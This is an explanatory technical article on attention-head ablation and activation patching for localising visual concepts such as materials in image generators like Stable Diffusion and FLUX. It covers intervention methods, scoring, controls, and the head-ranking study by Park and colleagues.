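# Attention-head ablation and the localisation of visual concepts in image generators

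## Image generators, attention heads and what ablation removes

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written prompt, such as "a bowl made of copper", into a picture. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two well-known model families, start from random noise and remove it in stages. The network contains hundreds or thousands of attention heads, small parallel units that copy information between places, including from the words of the prompt to patches of the image. Attention-head ablation means switching off or altering some of these heads while the rest of the network runs as before, then checking what is missing from the picture. If the bowl turns to grey clay whenever a particular head is off, that head is probably involved in depicting copper.

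Researchers use ablation to localise concepts, which means finding the parts of the network that handle a concept, rather than the part of the picture that shows it. A concept is any visual property or thing that researchers can name and score in an image, such as a material, an animal or the relation "to the left of". In practice, an engineer who knew which heads produce nudity could turn them down and leave the rest of the model alone. In *What Concepts Lie Within?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try roughly this on FLUX.

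### From noise to picture

The network learns from spoiled images. A training program takes a real picture, mixes in a known amount of random noise, and adjusts the network until it can predict the noise from the mixture. If $z_t$ is the noisy image at noise level $t$, $c$ the prompt and $\epsilon$ the noise, training pushes down the squared error

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2 .$$

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion. The network works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, because pixels hold a lot of fine detail that takes computation to process but that people can't see. A separate decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels in a single pass.

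To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, a sampling rule removes part of it, and the result goes back into the same network for the next denoising step. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) run Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps; Zhang and colleagues run FLUX.1-dev for 28. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, which the network receives at every step. For the purposes of head ablation, FLUX uses the same loop, but it follows a variant that Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) describe in *ConceptAttention* as rectified flow. Training mixes an image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, and the model learns to move back along that line from noise to image.

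All the randomness comes from a random-number generator, and a seed is the number that starts it. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the whole image for a given model, prompt and settings, as *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) explains and *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) restates. The 2020 paper also found that images from the same starting noise shared most of their high-level features even when one run took 20 steps and another 1,000. Other samplers inject fresh noise along the way, so the seed has to reproduce those later draws too. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) compared runs that had different starting noise and even used different models. When the runs shared their injected noise, the cosine similarity of their intermediate states (1 means two vectors point the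 same way) rose to nearly 1.0 within about 20 steps, whereas with separate injected noise it stayed around 0.

An ablation experiment needs a fixed seed because two seeds give drastically different images for the same prompt, as Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*. If the model runs twice with the same seed and prompt, once intact and once with a head turned off, any difference between the images comes from that head.

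That difference can still include unrelated changes. When Hertz and colleagues kept the seed and changed only the prompt, from "lemon cake" to other cakes, the structure of the new images bore little relation to the original. Adding "white" to "dog" often changed the dog's shape. They also observed that the early steps fix the picture's structure, so a small disturbance early on can rearrange the scene. An ablation can probably do this too, just as a new word can. A changed picture is therefore weak evidence about copper in particular, and the experimenter has to score the copper itself over more than one seed.

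### Guidance

Most runs of Stable Diffusion also involve classifier-free guidance, a method from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the program sometimes replaces the prompt (in their own experiments, a class label) with an empty one, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without a condition. At each denoising step the sampler then asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives the form

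$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{empty}}+s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{empty}}),$$

which matches Ho and Salimans's own $(1+w)\,\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-w\,\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$ when $s=1+w$. Larger values buy better individual images at the price of variety.

Guidance affects how large an ablation's effect appears. Park and colleagues use a guidance scale of 7.5. If switching off a head shifts the prompted prediction by $\delta$ and leaves the empty-prompt prediction unchanged, the guided prediction moves by $7.5\delta$. If the ablation runs in both passes and shifts both predictions by the same $\delta$, the guided prediction moves by only $\delta$, since $7.5\delta-6.5\delta=\delta$. Two laboratories could therefore ablate the same head and report quite different effects because one ablated it only in the prompted pass and the other in both.

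### What one head computes

An attention layer works on tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in the prompt, or a small patch of the image, and each one has a vector of numbers attached to it. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined the version of attention that these image models use. For each token that receives information, the head computes a query vector. For each token that it can draw on, it computes a key and a value. Learned matrices produce all three. The dot product of a query and a key measures how well they match, and a function called softmax converts a row of such scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Stacking the queries, keys and values into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gives

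$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \text{head output}=AV,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ stops the dot products from growing with $d$; large scores would make softmax put nearly all its weight on one token and leave training with almost no gradient to follow.

If the prompt is "a copper bowl", a patch on the side of the bowl might have scaled scores of 0 for "a", 2 for "copper" and 1 for "bowl". Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The head's output for that patch is then a weighted average of the three value vectors, with about two-thirds of the weight on the one for "copper".

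The attention map, the matrix $A$, shows where the head attends but not what it copies from there, which depends on the value vectors and the projection that follows. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two are separable. A head may put most of its weight on "copper" yet pass on information unrelated to colour or shine.

### Why a head can be taken out

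A layer with $h$ heads runs them in parallel, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues describe the layer as laying the $h$ outputs side by side and multiplying the result by one output matrix $W^O$. On the face of it this blends the heads together. Elhage and colleagues show that it doesn't. Cut $W^O$ into $h$ horizontal blocks, one for each head. In the multiplication, the columns that come from head $i$ only ever meet the rows of block $i$, so

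$$[A_1V_1,\;\dots,\;A_hV_h]\,W^O=\sum_{i=1}^{h}A_iV_iW^O_i .$$

The layer adds this sum to the tokens' existing vectors. Each head contributes one term, and ablating head $j$ deletes or alters its term, $A_jV_jW^O_j$. The experimenter may set the term to zero, shrink it, reverse it, or change only some of the weights in $A_j$. Ablation doesn't change what the other heads in the layer compute.

Elhage and colleagues analysed language models, and left out biases and layer normalisation to simplify the algebra. But the step above needs only a linear output projection, and both Hertz and colleagues and Park and colleagues describe one in the layers through which the prompt enters an image generator. Helbling and colleagues describe how FLUX also scales the projected output by a further set of numbers before the layer adds it back. This scales each head's term in the sum, so the heads' contributions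 can still be separated.

The clean separation holds only within the layer. Later layers compute different queries, keys and values from the altered vectors. The next denoising step starts from a different latent, and the ablation is applied again, up to 50 times for one image. The experimenter therefore removes a precisely defined quantity but observes all the effects of removing it, including any compensation by later layers.

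### Cross-attention and joint attention

In Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL, the denoising network is a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes the image at several resolutions, with attention layers at some of them. The prompt enters through cross-attention, where queries come from the image tokens, and keys and values come from the prompt tokens. Convolutions and separate attention layers relate image patches to each other. A cross-attention head therefore has a narrow function, which makes it convenient to ablate. Some diffusion transformers, such as PixArt, replace the U-Net with a stack of transformer blocks but keep the separate cross-attention layers.

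FLUX does away with the separation. Its joint attention puts prompt tokens and image tokens into one sequence, and every token can read from every other. Zhang and colleagues divide the resulting attention map into four blocks:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}A^{\text{text reads text}} & A^{\text{text reads image}}\\[2pt] A^{\text{image reads text}} & A^{\text{image reads image}}\end{bmatrix}$$

They treat the lower-left block, in which image tokens attend to prompt tokens, as the equivalent of cross-attention. This seems right as a description of how information passes from the prompt to the image, but the equivalence is less exact for ablation.

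Zeroing a whole head in FLUX removes all four blocks, so the image loses some of the attention between its own patches as well as attention to the prompt. Matching a U-Net test requires editing only the lower-left block. The weights are also on a different scale, because each image token spreads a total weight of 1 over the prompt alone in cross-attention, but over both the prompt and the image in joint attention. Zhang and colleagues count 1,536 tokens for a 512 × 512 picture, 1,024 from the image and 512 from the prompt, and most of the weights they measure on a concept's word are close to zero. A raw weight of 0.05 could therefore be unremarkable in a U-Net and very high in FLUX.

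A U-Net feeds the same encoded prompt to every cross-attention layer, whereas FLUX, as Helbling and colleagues point out, updates the prompt's vectors layer by layer. Information about copper can therefore move from the token "copper" to neighbouring tokens, or into the image, before a later head runs. Blocking that head's attention to "copper" would then miss some of the information it receives about copper.

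### How many heads there are

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 cross-attention heads, 8 in each of 16 layers. Park and colleagues report 1,300 in Stable Diffusion XL. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), who built that model, describe its U-Net in *SDXL* as three times the size of those in earlier Stable Diffusion models, mainly because of extra attention blocks and a larger prompt input from a second text encoder.

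FLUX.1-dev has 1,368 attention heads, with 24 in each of its 57 blocks. Zhang and colleagues count 19 blocks that keep text and image in separate streams and 38 that merge them. (Helbling and colleagues count 18 of the first kind, which would lower the total by 24 heads.) The FLUX total includes every attention head in the network, since none handles only the prompt, while the other two totals leave out the heads that work only among image patches. The similar totals for XL and FLUX therefore don't mean that the two models have similar mechanisms for processing a prompt.

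### What "this head carries the concept" can mean

Researchers often write that a head "carries", "encodes" or "controls" a concept. These phrases can express at least three different claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the head attends to the concept's word, meaning that image tokens put a lot of weight on "copper" in that head's map. Anyone can check this without modifying the model. But the claim concerns only the attention weights $A_j$, and the term that the head adds is $A_jV_jW^O_j$. If the values contain nothing about copper, or if no later layer uses the head's output, the attention to "copper" has no effect on the bowl's material.

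A head is necessary for copper if copper fails to appear when the head is removed. This is the property ablation tests most directly, but the result can mislead in two ways. If removing a head wrecks the whole image, that head will count as necessary for copper and for everything else in the scene. A head that does supply copper will also look unnecessary if a second head supplies it too, which is a common worry where many components share a concept.

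A head is sufficient for copper if activating it, or transplanting its activity from another run, makes copper appear where it otherwise wouldn't have. Hertz and colleagues transplanted the attention maps of the entire network. They generated a picture of a bicycle, changed the word to "car", and overwrote the new run's maps with the old ones at every denoising step while keeping the values from the new prompt. The new picture still showed a bicycle. The maps taken together can therefore impose an object's shape, even against the prompt, but the experiment doesn't show whether any single head could do so.

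A head can easily be necessary for a concept without being sufficient, or the reverse. Suppose two heads each add enough copper to colour the bowl. Either is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary, and an experimenter who ablates them one at a time will find no effect. Now suppose instead that one head marks which patches belong to the bowl and the other supplies the metallic look. The bowl then needs both heads to look copper. Ablating heads in pairs would expose the first arrangement, but there are many pairs to test. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 8,128 possible pairs of cross-attention heads, and FLUX.1-dev has 935,028 pairs of heads.

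## How to test whether a head carries a concept

A head-ablation test compares two sets of images that differ only in what the experimenter did to a few heads. Details vary, but a full test has six steps:

1. Choose the heads, usually by ranking all of them on something cheap to measure, such as how much attention they put on the concept's word.
2. Alter those heads at every denoising step and leave the rest of the network alone.
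3. Generate images from the same prompts and seeds, with and without the alteration.
4. Score each image for the target concept, say copper.
5. Score the same images for other concepts and for overall quality.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with control heads that have no known connection to copper.

### Effect and specificity

Write $s_X(p,r)$ for the score of concept $X$ in the image that the intact model makes from prompt $p$ and seed $r$, and $s_X^{H}(p,r)$ for the score after the experimenter has altered a set of heads $H$. The effect of $H$ on $X$ is the mean drop over all $N$ combinations of prompt and seed:

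$$E_X(H)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p,r}\left[s_X(p,r)-s_X^{H}(p,r)\right].$$

Each drop compares two images that grew from the same noise, so a seed that happens to give a dull bowl doesn't distort the head's measured effect. The mean drop still needs an error margin. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) compared paired images for 553 prompts in Stable Diffusion 3. They bootstrapped their error margins by recomputing the mean on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

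Specificity is the drop for the target concept minus the average drop for a set $O$ of other concepts:

$$S_X(H)=E_X(H)-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{Y\in O}E_Y(H).$$

Suppose removing a head lowers the score for "copper" by 0.30 and the scores for "bowl" and "table" by 0.28 on average. The specificity is the difference, 0.02, so the head probably matters for the whole picture. If the other scores fall by only 0.03, the specificity is 0.27. The subtraction makes sense only when the scores share a scale, so getting them all from one scorer is safest.

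Removing a head can have a large effect on a task even if the head is not specific to that task. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on copying a word from earlier in the text. Removing one of the five most important heads cut the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for a random head. But removing them also hurt performance on an unrelated arithmetic task, and subtracting that damage left a specificity of 0.139. Random sets of heads scored at least as high about 8% of the time. In a larger rerun, the specificity fell to 0.056, and random sets matched it 27% of the time. These heads clearly matter to the model, but there is no solid evidence that their role is specific to copying.

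### Ways to alter a head

Researchers use the word "ablation" for several different operations. A small example shows how far apart the results can be.

A prompt might have three tokens: a start marker, "copper" and "bowl". In one head, a patch on the side of the bowl might have attention weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 on them. If one direction in the head's value vectors stands for copper, and the tokens have values of 0, 1 and 0 along it, the head adds 0.2 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.7 units of copper to the patch.

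| What the experimenter does | Weights on start, "copper", "bowl" | Copper that the head adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Sets the head's output to zero | no longer matter | 0 |
| Swaps in the head's average output over many prompts | no longer matter | near 0 if few prompts mention copper |
| Swaps in the head's output from "a clay bowl" | no longer matter | 0, with some clay instead |
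| Masks the token "copper" | 0.2, 0, 0.1 | 0 |
| Scales the logits almost to zero | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Multiplies the two word weights by −2 | 0.2, −1.4, −0.2 | −1.4 |

Zeroing the head and masking the word both reduce the head's copper contribution to 0. But zeroing also deletes everything else the head was adding, including whatever it took from "bowl" and the start marker, while masking keeps those contributions. The experimenter can mask the word by setting its weight to zero after softmax, as in the table, or by pushing its score far down before softmax, as Wu and Summa do by subtracting 10,000. Masking before softmax raises the remaining weights to 0.67 and 0.33, so the head adds more of everything else.

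*Dominant vs. Dominated* (Jeong and Lee, 2025) ablates heads in Stable Diffusion by multiplying their logits, the scores that go into softmax, by 0.00001. This makes the scores nearly equal, so softmax gives every token nearly the same weight. The operation flattens the head's attention but doesn't remove its output. The head still adds a plain average of the prompt's value vectors to every patch. In the three-token example, almost half of the copper remains. A head that had given "copper" a weight of only 0.05 would add more copper than before. The problem is smaller with real prompts, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads each one to 77 tokens, which makes an equal share about 0.013.

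The factor of −2 comes from Park and colleagues, who apply it to the words of the prompt and leave the start and end markers unchanged. In the examples where they varied the factor, values below 0 weakened the concept, and lower values weakened it more, as the arithmetic would suggest. If the patch receives 2.0 units of copper, 0.7 from this head and 1.3 from others, zeroing the head leaves 1.3, and the bowl probably still looks like copper. Multiplying the head's contribution by −2 leaves 1.3 − 1.4 = −0.1, which removes the copper even though the other heads still supply 1.3.

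These operations test different things. Zeroing a head tests whether the picture depends on it at all. Masking tests whether the picture depends on what the head takes from the word "copper". Flattening the weights tests whether it matters where the head attends. Applying a negative factor tests whether the head can remove copper from the picture, which it may be able to do even if the picture doesn't depend on it.

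Zeroing also has to happen before the layer multiplies its heads' outputs by the output matrix $W^O$. After that step, every number is a sum over all the heads, so zeroing a block of numbers removes part of every head's contribution. Huang found this mistake in existing code. The effects it gave for GPT-2's heads had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and its five most important heads included none of the correct top five. Image generators combine their heads in the same way, so the mistake would presumably distort the results there too.

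### What to put in the head's place

Setting a head's output to zero can mislead, because the later layers were not trained with that output missing. If the head adds roughly the same vector for every prompt, those layers may rely on that vector, and zeroing the head disturbs them in ways unrelated to a concept such as copper.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm from ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the particular input. Spoofing is the damage from the replacement itself, which may resemble the signal for a different input or clash with what the rest of the network is computing. Only deletion is evidence of what the component was for. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm on average, which they find by gradient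 descent. An output drawn at random, independently of the input, does at least as much harm on average, because its expected harm is an average over constants. Any extra harm from another input-independent replacement must therefore be spoofing.

GPT-2 small was tested on completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, replacing its output with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much harm as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using its average output, and 17.7% as much as using its output from a random other prompt. By this account, most of the harm from a typical zero ablation comes from spoofing.

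Later work on language models doesn't settle how much this matters in practice:

- *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads that matter for school mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B. The drop was 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with averages, on a percentage scale.
- Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, repeated their zero-ablation experiments with averages and drew the same conclusions.
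- *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) had trouble with averages. Replacing either a set of reasoning heads or a set of heads from the base model lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so the test couldn't tell the two sets apart. The paper kept to zeros, and treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

The choice of replacement value probably matters less for identifying a handful of heads with very large effects than for ranking hundreds of heads with small ones. If searching for the best constant is impractical, an experimenter can at least try both zeros and averages and check that the same heads have the largest effects.

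### Activation patching

Ablation mostly bears on whether a head is necessary. The usual way to test whether it is sufficient is activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a procedure with three runs. For an image generator it would go as follows:

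1. Run "a copper bowl" and save the head's output at every denoising step.
2. Run "a clay bowl" from the same seed and score the image for copper.
3. Run "a clay bowl" again, overwrite the head's output at each step with the saved one, and score that image too.

The result is easiest to read as a fraction,

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{clay}}}{s_{\text{copper}}-s_{\text{clay}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if the clay bowl now looks as coppery as the original.

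The experimenter can also copy in the opposite direction, putting the clay run's output into the copper run, to test whether the head is necessary. This is the "clay bowl" row of the table above. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the two directions aren't symmetric. (The paper calls copying from the clean run "denoising", which is unrelated to the denoising steps of an image generator.) If two heads each supply enough copper for the whole bowl, copying either one's output into the clay run will reveal its role, but copying clay into the copper run one head at a time will change nothing. If copper needs both heads together, copying one head's output into the clay run will change nothing, but copying clay into either head in the copper run will reveal that head's role.

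Patching only finds heads whose activity differs between the two prompts. Suppose one head marks the bowl's patches and another supplies the metallic look. If both prompts contain a bowl, the marking head behaves much the same in both runs, so the metallic head will look sufficient by itself, even though it is sufficient only when the picture already has a bowl. A second prompt that has no bowl, such as "a meadow", would give a different result.

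The result also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the key word for a similar one with adding random noise to the word's vector, and the two methods picked out different heads in GPT-2 small. In a factual-recall experiment on a larger GPT-2 model, which patched feed-forward layers rather than heads, noise made the effect look two to five times as concentrated at its peak. They recommend swapping words because noise produces vectors that did not occur in training. In a test for copper, that means replacing "copper" with "clay" rather than adding noise to its vector.

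Patching is harder to interpret in an image generator than in a single pass of a language model, because the copper and clay runs start from the same noise but drift apart. By step 20 the saved activity may belong to a bowl of a different shape, so the patch could bring in that shape along with the copper. Scoring shape as well as material would reveal this.

*Patch Explorer* (2025), an interactive tool for diffusion models, provides an example of sufficiency in images. Users can add a unicorn's horn to a horse by choosing heads, denoising steps and regions of the picture and altering the activity there. The result is striking, but we can't tell from a demonstration how often the method works.

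Even a reliable patch wouldn't show that the model normally uses that head for horns, or that no other head could have the same effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that patching studies often show that a component is sufficient and then call it the mechanism. It recommends testing in both directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

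### Changing the prompt and watching the heads

A head can also be scored without intervening on it directly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) delete one word from the prompt, keep the seed fixed, and run Stable Diffusion again. They record how much each prompt token contributes in each head before and after the deletion, and give the head a "spike score" based on how far the two distributions diverge.

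Deleting a concept's word from the prompt shows that the word affects both the image and the head's activity. It doesn't show that the change in the head causes the change in the image, because the word also affects every other cross-attention head.

In the three-token example, deleting "copper" means the head's weights on the start marker and "bowl" must rise from 0.2 and 0.1 so that together they sum to 1. A second head could have the same weights but value vectors that contain nothing about copper. Its attention would shift just as much, yet zeroing it would not remove any copper from the bowl. A measure that included the value vectors would rule out this case, but it still couldn't show whether any later layer uses what the head adds.

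Wu and Summa found a case in which strong attention was a poor guide to importance. In a middle layer of Stable Diffusion 3, the most-attended token received about 9.5% of the attention. When they masked the top token, chosen afresh for each head and step, the match between image and prompt changed by −0.0005, with a margin of error that included zero. Their result is about tokens, not whole heads, but the faulty inference from strong attention to importance is the same.

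Spike scores are still useful for shortlisting heads. Two runs give a score for every head, whereas ablating the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time takes 128 altered runs for each prompt and seed. Each shortlisted head then needs to be tested with its own intervention.

### Scoring the images

No scorer works well for every concept, and an ablation can make each of them fail in its own way.

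CLIP is a separate model that turns an image and a phrase into vectors. CLIP similarity is a graded score of how closely the two vectors point the same way, and it works with any phrase. Park and colleagues use it to compare their images with the concept words in the prompt. They also cite evidence that CLIP's text encoder encodes a sentence rather like a bag of words, so it may barely distinguish "a cup left of a bowl" from "a bowl left of a cup". Stable Diffusion 1.4 also uses a CLIP text encoder, so the scorer and the generator may have the same weaknesses.

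CLIP similarity can also stay nearly flat when an image changes a lot. When Wu and Summa masked the five most-attended tokens in one layer, CLIP similarity rose by 0.0011, while the score from a model trained on human preferences fell by 0.0020. Both changes are tiny, but in their experiments masking the most-attended tokens changed the images' appearance about six times as much as masking the same number of random tokens.

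An object detector draws labelled boxes around the things it recognises, so it is the natural choice for counting objects or checking whether the cup is to the left of the bowl. However, most detectors have a fixed list of object types, which is unlikely to include "copper". They are also trained mainly on ordinary photographs. If an ablation gives the bowl a strange texture, the detector may miss it, and the experimenter will record a visible bowl as missing.

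Vision-language models answer questions about a picture in words, so they can handle materials, styles and relations. Jeong and Lee ask one such model, Qwen2.5-VL, five yes-or-no questions about each concept and count the yeses. When they checked it against 17 people, the model agreed with the majority on 85% of images from prompts where one concept tends to crowd out another, and on 90% of images from prompts where both usually appear. This is accurate enough to detect large effects. But a vision-language model may also infer an answer from context, for instance that a shiny kitchen bowl is metal. If its mistakes become more common as images degrade, they won't cancel out when the intact and altered runs are compared.

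Human raters remain the reference for all of these, but they are slow and get careless. In a separate survey on ambiguous words, Park and colleagues showed a sample question with its answer at the start, repeated it without the answer at the end, and discarded everyone who got it wrong, which left 36 people. The workload is a bigger obstacle, since testing every cross-attention head in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 150 images each would mean rating 19,200 images, not counting controls.

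A ruined image contains no copper whichever scorer is used, so Jeong and Lee put badly degraded pictures in a separate category and don't count them as successful ablations.

The intact model's score must also leave room for ablation to change it. On Huang's arithmetic task, GPT-2 got 0% right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it got 99.5% right, and ablating a head could make the model much less confident without changing any answers. Log-probability showed changes in both cases. For images, a graded score has the same advantage over a yes or no. It also helps to include prompts on which the intact model sometimes fails. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning in language models, ablated heads only on problems that the intact model solved 10% to 90% of the time.

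### Controls

Removing any ten heads will do some harm, so the experiment needs a control. The simplest is to remove the same number of heads chosen at random. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five random heads lowered the school mathematics score by about 6%, compared with about 40% for the five selected heads.

A random set should also match the selected heads layer by layer, because removing heads does more damage in some layers than in others. *Thought Anchors*, whose selected heads cluster in late layers, uses a control that removes $k$ other heads from a layer for every $k$ selected heads removed from it. In Huang's experiment, where four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, matching raised the average control effect from 0.029 to 0.051. None of 1,000 matched sets reached the selected heads' 0.412. Matching is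 impossible when more than half of a layer's heads are selected. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, selecting five of a layer's eight cross-attention heads leaves only three for the control.

Huang could use 1,000 control sets because the calculation reused effects already measured one head at a time. Removing several heads together requires a separate batch of images for every control set. Park and colleagues, who weaken heads cumulatively in order of relevance, used only three random orders.

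Low-ranked heads are another common control, but a less demanding one. They are chosen for having little to do with copper, so a difference between the effects of removing top-ranked and low-ranked heads shows that the ranking contains some information, but not how the top heads compare with typical ones. Low-ranked heads may also matter a great deal for other concepts, as Park and colleagues warn, and removing enough of them will spoil the image anyway.

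Testing a head on held-out prompts, which were not used to select it, guards against mistaking luck for a real effect. Suppose that none of the 1,368 heads in FLUX.1-dev had any effect on copper, and that each head's measurement had some independent random error. The highest-scoring head would still typically score more than three standard errors above zero, because there are so many candidates. Testing it again on new prompts removes this selection bias. Huang selected heads on half of the examples and measured them on the other half, and the ranking of all 144 heads barely changed (a correlation of 0.974). For five of the nine concepts in their ablation test, including materials, Park and colleagues used test words that they had not used to rank the heads.

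The most demanding control is a double dissociation, in which one head affects one concept but not another, and a second head does the reverse. Suppose removing head A lowers the copper score by 0.40 and the score for a striped pattern by 0.05. Head A may be specific to copper, or copper may just be easier to disrupt than stripes, whichever head is removed. If removing head B then lowers the stripe score by 0.40 and the copper score by 0.05, the second explanation can't account for both results, because copper would have to be both easier and harder to disrupt than stripes.

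Components can pass the random-set control but fail a comparison with components identified for other tasks. Li and Subramani identified the components of five language models that mattered for each of six tasks. For most tasks, removing these components did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type. But removing the components identified for other tasks did nearly as much damage. With one method of identifying components, removing a task's own set reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set; with a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The sets included feed-forward blocks as well as heads, and in the one model they examined closely, most of the components shared across tasks were feed-forward blocks. The few shared heads also had general-purpose roles, so the same problem may affect tests of attention heads.

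## Stable Diffusion: weakening heads in order of relevance to a concept

Park and colleagues (ICLR 2025) first ranked the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by how well each one matches a concept, without intervening on the model. They then weakened the heads cumulatively in that order and tracked how soon the concept disappeared from the image. If the ranking is accurate, copper should disappear sooner when the top-ranked heads for materials are weakened first than when they are weakened last.

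### Ranking the heads

The ranking for a concept comes from its head relevance vector (HRV), a list of 128 scores, one per head. Park and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to choose 34 common visual concepts and ten words for each. The words for Material are wood, metal, plastic, glass, fabric, paper, stone, rubber, leather and ceramic. Other concepts include Animals, Color, Weather Conditions and Brand Logos.

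They then generated 2,100 images. For 1,000 of them the prompt was "A photo of a" followed by a class name from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The other 1,100 prompts came from PromptHero, a collection of prompts, and added variety. At each of the 50 denoising steps, the program ran a side calculation for every head:

1. Draw one word at random from each concept's ten, which gives 34 words such as "white", "dog" and "metal".
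2. Encode each word separately with the model's text encoder, drop the start and end markers, and turn what is left into keys with the head's own key matrix.
3. Match these keys against the queries that the head has just computed for the image patches, and apply softmax, so that each patch spreads a weight of 1 over the 34 words.
4. Average the weights over all patches, which leaves one number per concept.
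5. Add one point to the head's entry in the list of the concept with the highest number.

The side calculation doesn't affect the image, and the 34 words needn't be related to the prompt. Each head assigns 2,100 × 50 = 105,000 points, for a total of about 13.4 million across all heads. At the end, the program scales each concept's list so that its 128 entries add up to 128. The average entry is therefore 1, and an entry of 3 means that the concept gets three times as many points from that head as it does from the average head.

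### Why only the best match scores

Park and colleagues give the full point to the largest of the 34 numbers (the "argmax"), however close the others are, because the scores differ widely in scale between heads. Before softmax, the average size of the scores was 4.11 in the head with the largest scores and 0.51 in the head with the smallest, a factor of 8.1.

Suppose one head gives three concepts scores of 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and another gives them 4, 2 and 0. The order and proportions are the same, but softmax turns the first set into weights of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25 and the second into 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the program added up these weights, the second head would contribute about twice as much as the first to the top concept's list merely because its scores are larger, whereas under the one-point rule each head contributes 1.

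The drawback is that only the closest match earns points, so a head that matches Material well but always matches Texture slightly better would get none for Material. Drawing the words at random reduces this problem, since a poorly matching word for Texture will sometimes make Material the closer match. But the list still records how often a head matched a concept better than 33 others, rather than how well it matched.

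The lists also pool all 50 denoising steps, which could hide a head that matches one concept early and another late. To check, Park and colleagues built a separate list for each concept at each step, 1,700 in all, and plotted them with t-SNE, which places similar lists close together. The lists clustered by concept but not by step, and the researchers concluded that the step has little influence on which heads match which concept.

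For their second check, they averaged the lists over all 34 concepts, leaving one list per step, and found that the 50 results pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Some of this agreement is built into the scoring, so the check is less informative than it looks. Each head gives out one point per image at each step, so in raw counts its average over concepts is always 2,100/34, or about 62, whatever it matches. Scaling the lists before averaging would loosen this constraint but not remove it. The t-SNE plot doesn't have this problem, but it only shows what the heads match, and a head could match Material at every step yet affect the bowl's material at only a few of them.

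### Reversing heads one after another

The weakening method began as an editing tool. Hertz and colleagues wanted users to be able to set how much snow lies on a "snowy mountain" or how fluffy a "fluffy red ball" is, since such amounts are hard to put into words. They multiplied the attention to one chosen word by a number between −2 and 2 and left the attention to the other words unchanged. They used Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, and applied the number across its cross-attention without selecting particular heads.

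Park and colleagues multiply the attention to all the content words by −2, the bottom of that range, but only in selected heads. For the prompt "a bowl made of copper", weakening a head reverses its attention to both "bowl" and "copper". If the copper disappears and the bowl stays, the selectivity must come from the choice of heads.

They weakened the heads in two orders, from most to least relevant and from least to most relevant. In their published example for Material, the look of copper disappeared after they weakened the 11 top-ranked heads. When they started from the bottom of the ranking, it lasted until they had weakened 71. The Material ranking was built from ten words, including "metal" and "stone" but not "copper", so in this example it carried over to a new material.

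The paper repeats the analysis on the 1,300 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion XL. A sofa vanished after 211 heads were weakened starting with those most relevant to Furniture, compared with 711 starting with the least relevant. These are 16% and 55% of the heads, fairly close to the 9% and 55% for the copper in the other model. Each pair of numbers comes from a single illustrated example. The paper shows dozens more pictures for both models, and these look similar, but it gives no average number of heads at which a concept disappears.

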